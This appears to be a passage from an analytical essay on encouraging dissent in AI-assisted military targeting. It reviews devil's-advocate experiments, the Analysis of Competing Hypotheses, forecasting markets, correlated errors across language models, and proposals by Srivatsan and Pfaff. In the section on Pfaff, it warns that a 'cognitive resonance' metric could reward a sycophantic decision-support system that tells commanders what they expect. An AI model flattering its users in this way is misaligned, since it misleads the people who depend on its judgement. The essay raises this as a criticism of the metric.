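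Headquarters that worry about conformity often appoint someone to argue against the plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant favoured low compensation in a legal case and learned that two others agreed. A third, B, either agreed or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed B's dissent was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both cases. Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

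Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who believed the position they argued, and one who believed the opposite. People produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says this is because nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. She adds that even a mistaken dissenter helps, because breaking the majority's unanimity frees other people to think.

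These were short laboratory tasks in which participants risked nothing by disagreeing. A captain who sincerely disagrees with a general risks a good deal, which is partly why armies assign the role of dissenter. Assigned dissent still has some value. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared it with dialectic inquiry, in which a group debates two opposing plans. Among 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. The sensible compromise is to assign the role to someone who already has doubts.

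Sincere critics can be wrong. In 1976 a group of outside experts called Team B challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces, and the agency moved towards their gloomier view. Several of Team B's claims turned out to be exaggerated. The organisers had chosen members known for their hard line on the Soviet Union, so the members' agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

### Trials of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

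The best-known structured method for intelligence analysts is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how consistent each pair is, from −2 to 2. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis and chooses the one with the least evidence against it.

Because ACH counts only the evidence against a hypothesis, it can produce odd results. Suppose "launcher" scores 2 on four pieces of evidence and −2 on a fifth, while "pipe" scores 0 on the first four and −1 on the fifth. ACH ranks pipe higher, by −1 to −2, despite four strong matches for launcher. It also has no step to account for how common launchers were to begin with.

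*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a trial in which 50 British analysts were randomly assigned to use this method (ACH) or whatever approach they liked. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. An analysis of their probabilities found no benefit from ACH. The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Four probabilities that should have added up to 100 percent added up to 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without it.

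ACH did make its users much better at judging which facts were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 for the others. But they didn't turn this into better probabilities. The trial also put ACH at a disadvantage because the tribes differed greatly in size, a condition under which Dhami and colleagues expected it to depart from the correct calculation. The trial supplied all four hypotheses, so it can't show whether drawing the table would lead an analyst to write down "irrigation pipe" in the first place, which is the benefit that matters most for narrowing.

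Simple arithmetic helped these analysts more than ACH did. Adjusting each person's four answers to add up to 100 percent cut the average error by 35 percent, and averaging all 50 people's answers brought the reduction to 61 percent. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. Random numbers improved about as much when averaged, so some of the gain comes from extreme answers cancelling out, but only the analysts got better at ranking the tribes. A headquarters could have three people write down estimates separately before a meeting, which would also prevent the cascades that start when they speak in turn.

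### Forecasting tournaments and the classified market

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament for teams forecasting world events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, relied on volunteers without access to secrets. In a popular version of the story, its best volunteers, the "superforecasters", beat cleared analysts by 30 percent.

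*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes the win over the analysts to the project's best method of combining volunteers' forecasts, and calls it a misconception to credit the volunteers alone. An algorithm weighted and combined the volunteers' probabilities, while the analysts traded on a prediction market, where the price serves as the forecast. Part of the advantage came from this difference in method, and the comparison can't show how much came from the forecasters themselves. Even a tie between the volunteers and the analysts would be interesting, because outsiders are a readily available second opinion. But the volunteers were forecasting public events such as elections, and they would have had little to offer on a question about one lorry at one depot.

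The analysts' prediction market ran on a classified network. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared its accuracy with that of ordinary intelligence reports by posting 99 forecasts from 41 reports on the market. The reports stated likelihoods in words, so five other analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. The market's forecasts were more accurate than the reports'.

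Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes this result. The five readers had also given their own forecasts before opening the reports.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view at the end | 0.150 |

Five people working alone had matched the market and at the end did slightly better, although that difference could be chance. By then they had also seen information newer than the reports. Mandel argues that the readers' own opinions influenced their interpretations, and that the reports scored poorly partly because it is hard to extract a number from prose. The market's traders had other advantages, such as choosing their own questions and revising their forecasts whenever they liked.

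Either way, a commander who reads the prose has the same difficulty as the five readers. Mandel proposes a fairer trial that gives analysts and the market the same questions and has some analysts answer in numbers and others in the official vocabulary.

### What American standards require

That vocabulary comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which has seven terms for probability. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80 percent, so a scorer can use the midpoint. The directive also tells analysts to assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. The 2004 law that created the post of director of national intelligence requires the director to bring differences in analytic judgement to policymakers' attention.

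These are good rules, and they would have covered the pipe hypothesis if the analyst had been writing a finished assessment. But the directive is written for analytic products, so a row in a target database or a yellow box on a Maven screen doesn't have to include an alternative. An armed force could extend the rule by requiring any target description that began as an uncertain judgement to include the second most likely explanation.

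### How often language models make the same mistake

Maven's users now have models from more than one company. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives strong reasons not to treat agreement between models as confirmation that an answer is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch by asking another model.

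Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the Kish formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators on the same questions. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The human majority can be wrong about ambiguous sentences, so a few of the models' errors may be defensible readings. Weighting the models by accuracy, or with Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11 percent of the gap.

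Rough numerical estimates, such as how many launchers are in a district, may be worse. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) calculates that 30 estimates from different small models are worth 1.65 independent ones. By the same formula, 30 estimates from one model are worth about 1.1.

Correlated forecasting errors are weaker evidence of shared bias than they first appear. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the errors of three older models on 568 questions correlated at 0.77, and cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias.

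*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports the largest test of recent models. All 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 5.2 percent of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models. This figure rests on only 17 problems. Combining models rarely beat using the best one alone, although a mixed group beat repeated answers from one model when their quality was similar.

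Chen's results also suggest that a planner who uses several models to look for rival explanations would do better to see the minority answers than the winning one. The right answer is often among those the models give, but a vote discards it. On a hard multiple-choice test, the best of 15 models was right on 85 percent of the questions, while at least one of the 15 was right on 97 percent. A few of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. On an easier set of questions, software that tried to predict which model to trust recovered almost none of the possible gain.

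None of these studies used intelligence reports. Models that all read the same retrieved documents would probably agree even more, because a mistaken database entry would lead to errors in all their outputs.

### Provenance and prompts for counter-arguments

Software changes can preserve some of the information that the models and databases now discard. Keeping each annotator's vote beside the final label would let a later user see that three of five analysts called the shed civilian. The screen could also show "three reports, one origin" next to the lorry. The agency that owns the source could give every report derived from it the same random code, which would show that the reports share an origin without identifying the source. An insider might still learn something from which reports share a code, so the most sensitive sources would need an exception.

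A system can also prompt a model to argue against its own recommendation. IARPA has funded the REASON programme to build software that points out missing evidence and weak reasoning in analysts' drafts. But a language model can write a plausible objection to anything. If it produced a convincing one for 85 percent of bad plans and 80 percent of good ones, a convincing objection would raise the odds that a plan is bad by a factor of only 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06. If the figures were 75 and 30 percent, the factor would be 2.5, and the objection would deserve attention. Developers can measure these rates on old plans before anyone relies on the feature.

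A model instructed to disagree is also an assigned devil's advocate. Nemeth's results are a reason to test whether officers reconsider or merely think of rebuttals, though the results don't show how people react to software in that role. Requiring the model to cite a document should help, because officers can check the document even if they discount an objection the model was told to make.

### Srivatsan's proposals

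Srivatsan proposes several ways for India's armed forces to break the loop he describes. A "dissent mode" would argue against the commander's preferred plan, and the software would treat agreement without dissent as a warning. A "Red Cell Officer" could bypass the chain of command and would certify that somebody had considered the dissents. Interfaces would slow down the most consequential choices, and wargames would feed models contradictory data and reward planners who found failures. He reports no trials of these measures, but recommends a six-month pilot of a "pre-mortem" in one joint command. A pre-mortem normally means imagining that a plan has failed and asking why.

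His most practical idea is that commanders should state in advance what observations would invalidate the plan. For the depot, this might be a picture of men unloading pipe, or the lorry staying put when nearby launcher units move. This takes a few minutes and lets the drone crews know what to look for. Commanders also find it less embarrassing to change their minds, because they have already agreed to the conditions.

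He also wants independent AI systems with different assumptions to assess the same strike, so that agreement would increase confidence and disagreement would bring in a person. The rule for disagreement is sounder than the rule for agreement. If two models are each right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, they are right 94 percent of the time when they agree. With the error correlation in Kohli's study, the figure is 87 percent. Srivatsan recognises that models trained on the same doctrine echo each other, but the civilian research suggests that different training wouldn't be enough to make their errors independent.

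The Red Cell Officer would be valuable if he could carry an analyst's objection past the analyst's own agency, a benefit Srivatsan doesn't stress. Sam Adams lacked such an outlet in 1967. An officer who only signs a form to confirm that dissents exist adds nothing.

### Pfaff's measures of fit

Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that nobody can check in advance whether an AI-written plan will work, and that a good plan can still fail. He therefore proposes judging the whole system of people, software and data by how well it fits its environment. Representational fit includes accuracy, anomaly detection and the display of uncertainty. Inference fit covers the quality of hypotheses, and output and adaptability fit covers decisions and learning from feedback.

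Several of these measures would detect narrowing. To score a hypothesis's plausibility, staff list its rivals and rate how far each one explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. Unlike analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), this method gives a hypothesis credit for evidence that supports it. Another measure is whether the system keeps generating alternative plans and goals as feedback arrives.

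Other measures could reward narrowing. Pfaff counts consistency with doctrine in a hypothesis's favour, and he adopts a standard called "cognitive resonance", which scores from 0 to 1 how closely recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A perfectly sycophantic system would score 1. Pfaff also warns that experience can reinforce bias and tells soldiers to question outputs, so he doesn't want sycophancy, but a contractor paid to raise the score could easily do so by making the system more sycophantic. A safer version would measure resonance only on past cases where the commander's expectation was wrong, and count a high score as a failure.

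For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flags that are right) with recall *R* (the share of real anomalies flagged):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

In the earlier example of a target list with five buildings that had become civilian, software raised 54 flags and found four of the five. Its F1 score is about 0.14. A program that flagged one of the five and nothing else would score 0.33, although it would leave four civilian buildings on the list. An armed force should weight a missed building by the harm the mistake would cause.

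His monograph proposes these measures without testing them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends more ordinary precautions, including regularly certifying units that use such software, making an officer in each unit responsible for AI, and recording system flaws and user mistakes. Those records would supply the old cases that the other tests need.

### The costs of more dissent

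Delay is the most obvious drawback, but the staff time may be modest. Spending five minutes on the case against each of 340 strikes a day takes about 28 hours, or four people working seven-hour shifts. Waiting for another drone can be a bigger drawback. Suppose a second look takes 20 minutes and one launcher in 20 escapes in that time. For 100 lorries that each have an 88 percent chance of being launchers, perfect checks would let about four launchers escape and spare 12 harmless lorries. At 31 percent, they would let one or two escape and spare 69. Delaying every strike equally therefore makes little sense, but a commander can't tell which odds apply if the system counts copies of a report as confirmation.

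Like Maven's new checks, a dissent mode will raise false alarms, and officers will learn to ignore it if it objects to every target. Scoring its objections would show which kinds to keep.

Recording dissent can also expose secrets. An enemy who obtained a file listing every doubt about an army's targets would learn which deceptions were working. Asking outsiders to forecast whether a particular port will close also suggests that someone is planning around it. Restricting a prediction market to people in one compartment avoids this, but may leave too few traders to set a useful price.

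Finally, dissent can become a ritual. Staff learn to attach a weak objection to every plan because the form requires one, and the commander can then say that he considered alternatives. A headquarters can check for this by counting how often dissents change a plan, a target or even a request for more information. If none of 200 dissents did, the true rate at which they change anything is probably below 1.5 percent, and either the plans are extraordinarily good or nobody is using the dissents. Rewarding officers simply for disagreeing would make this worse, but rewarding them for accurate probabilities would not.

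### Which stage each remedy reaches

| Remedy | Stage it acts on | Effect on security limits |
|---|---|---|
| Random drone flights to unlikely places | Collection | None |
| Separate written estimates before a meeting | Recording and review | None |
| Dissents with probabilities, scored later | Recording and decision | None, if stored with the same restrictions as the report |
| Origin codes on reports | Database and retrieval | Small: reveals which reports share a source |
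| Annotators' votes kept with labels | Training | None |
| Rank-swap and source-removal tests | Retrieval and ranking | None, if the testers have access |
| Minority answers from several models | Ranking and display | Each model needs approval for the classified network |
| Conditions that would invalidate a plan | Decision | None |
| Outside forecasters | Decision | The questions may reveal plans |
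| Independent review of exclusions | What the system may contain | Can change the limits |

Most of these remedies don't change security limits, so they can only help the system make better use of information it already has. They would restore the junior analyst's comment, but not the intercepted call about the pipe.

Running the source-removal test in reverse, by adding a withheld source, can help with that. Someone cleared for both the call and the target list gives the planner's question to a separate copy of the system, once with the call and once without it. Adding the call lowers the estimated chance of a launcher from 31 percent to about 5 percent. The planner still hasn't seen the call, but the tester now knows that excluding it could lead to a strike on a delivery of pipe, and that the call's owner should either write a version the planner can read or object to the strike. If adding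 a withheld document doesn't change the answers to a hundred such questions, reviewing its restriction can wait.
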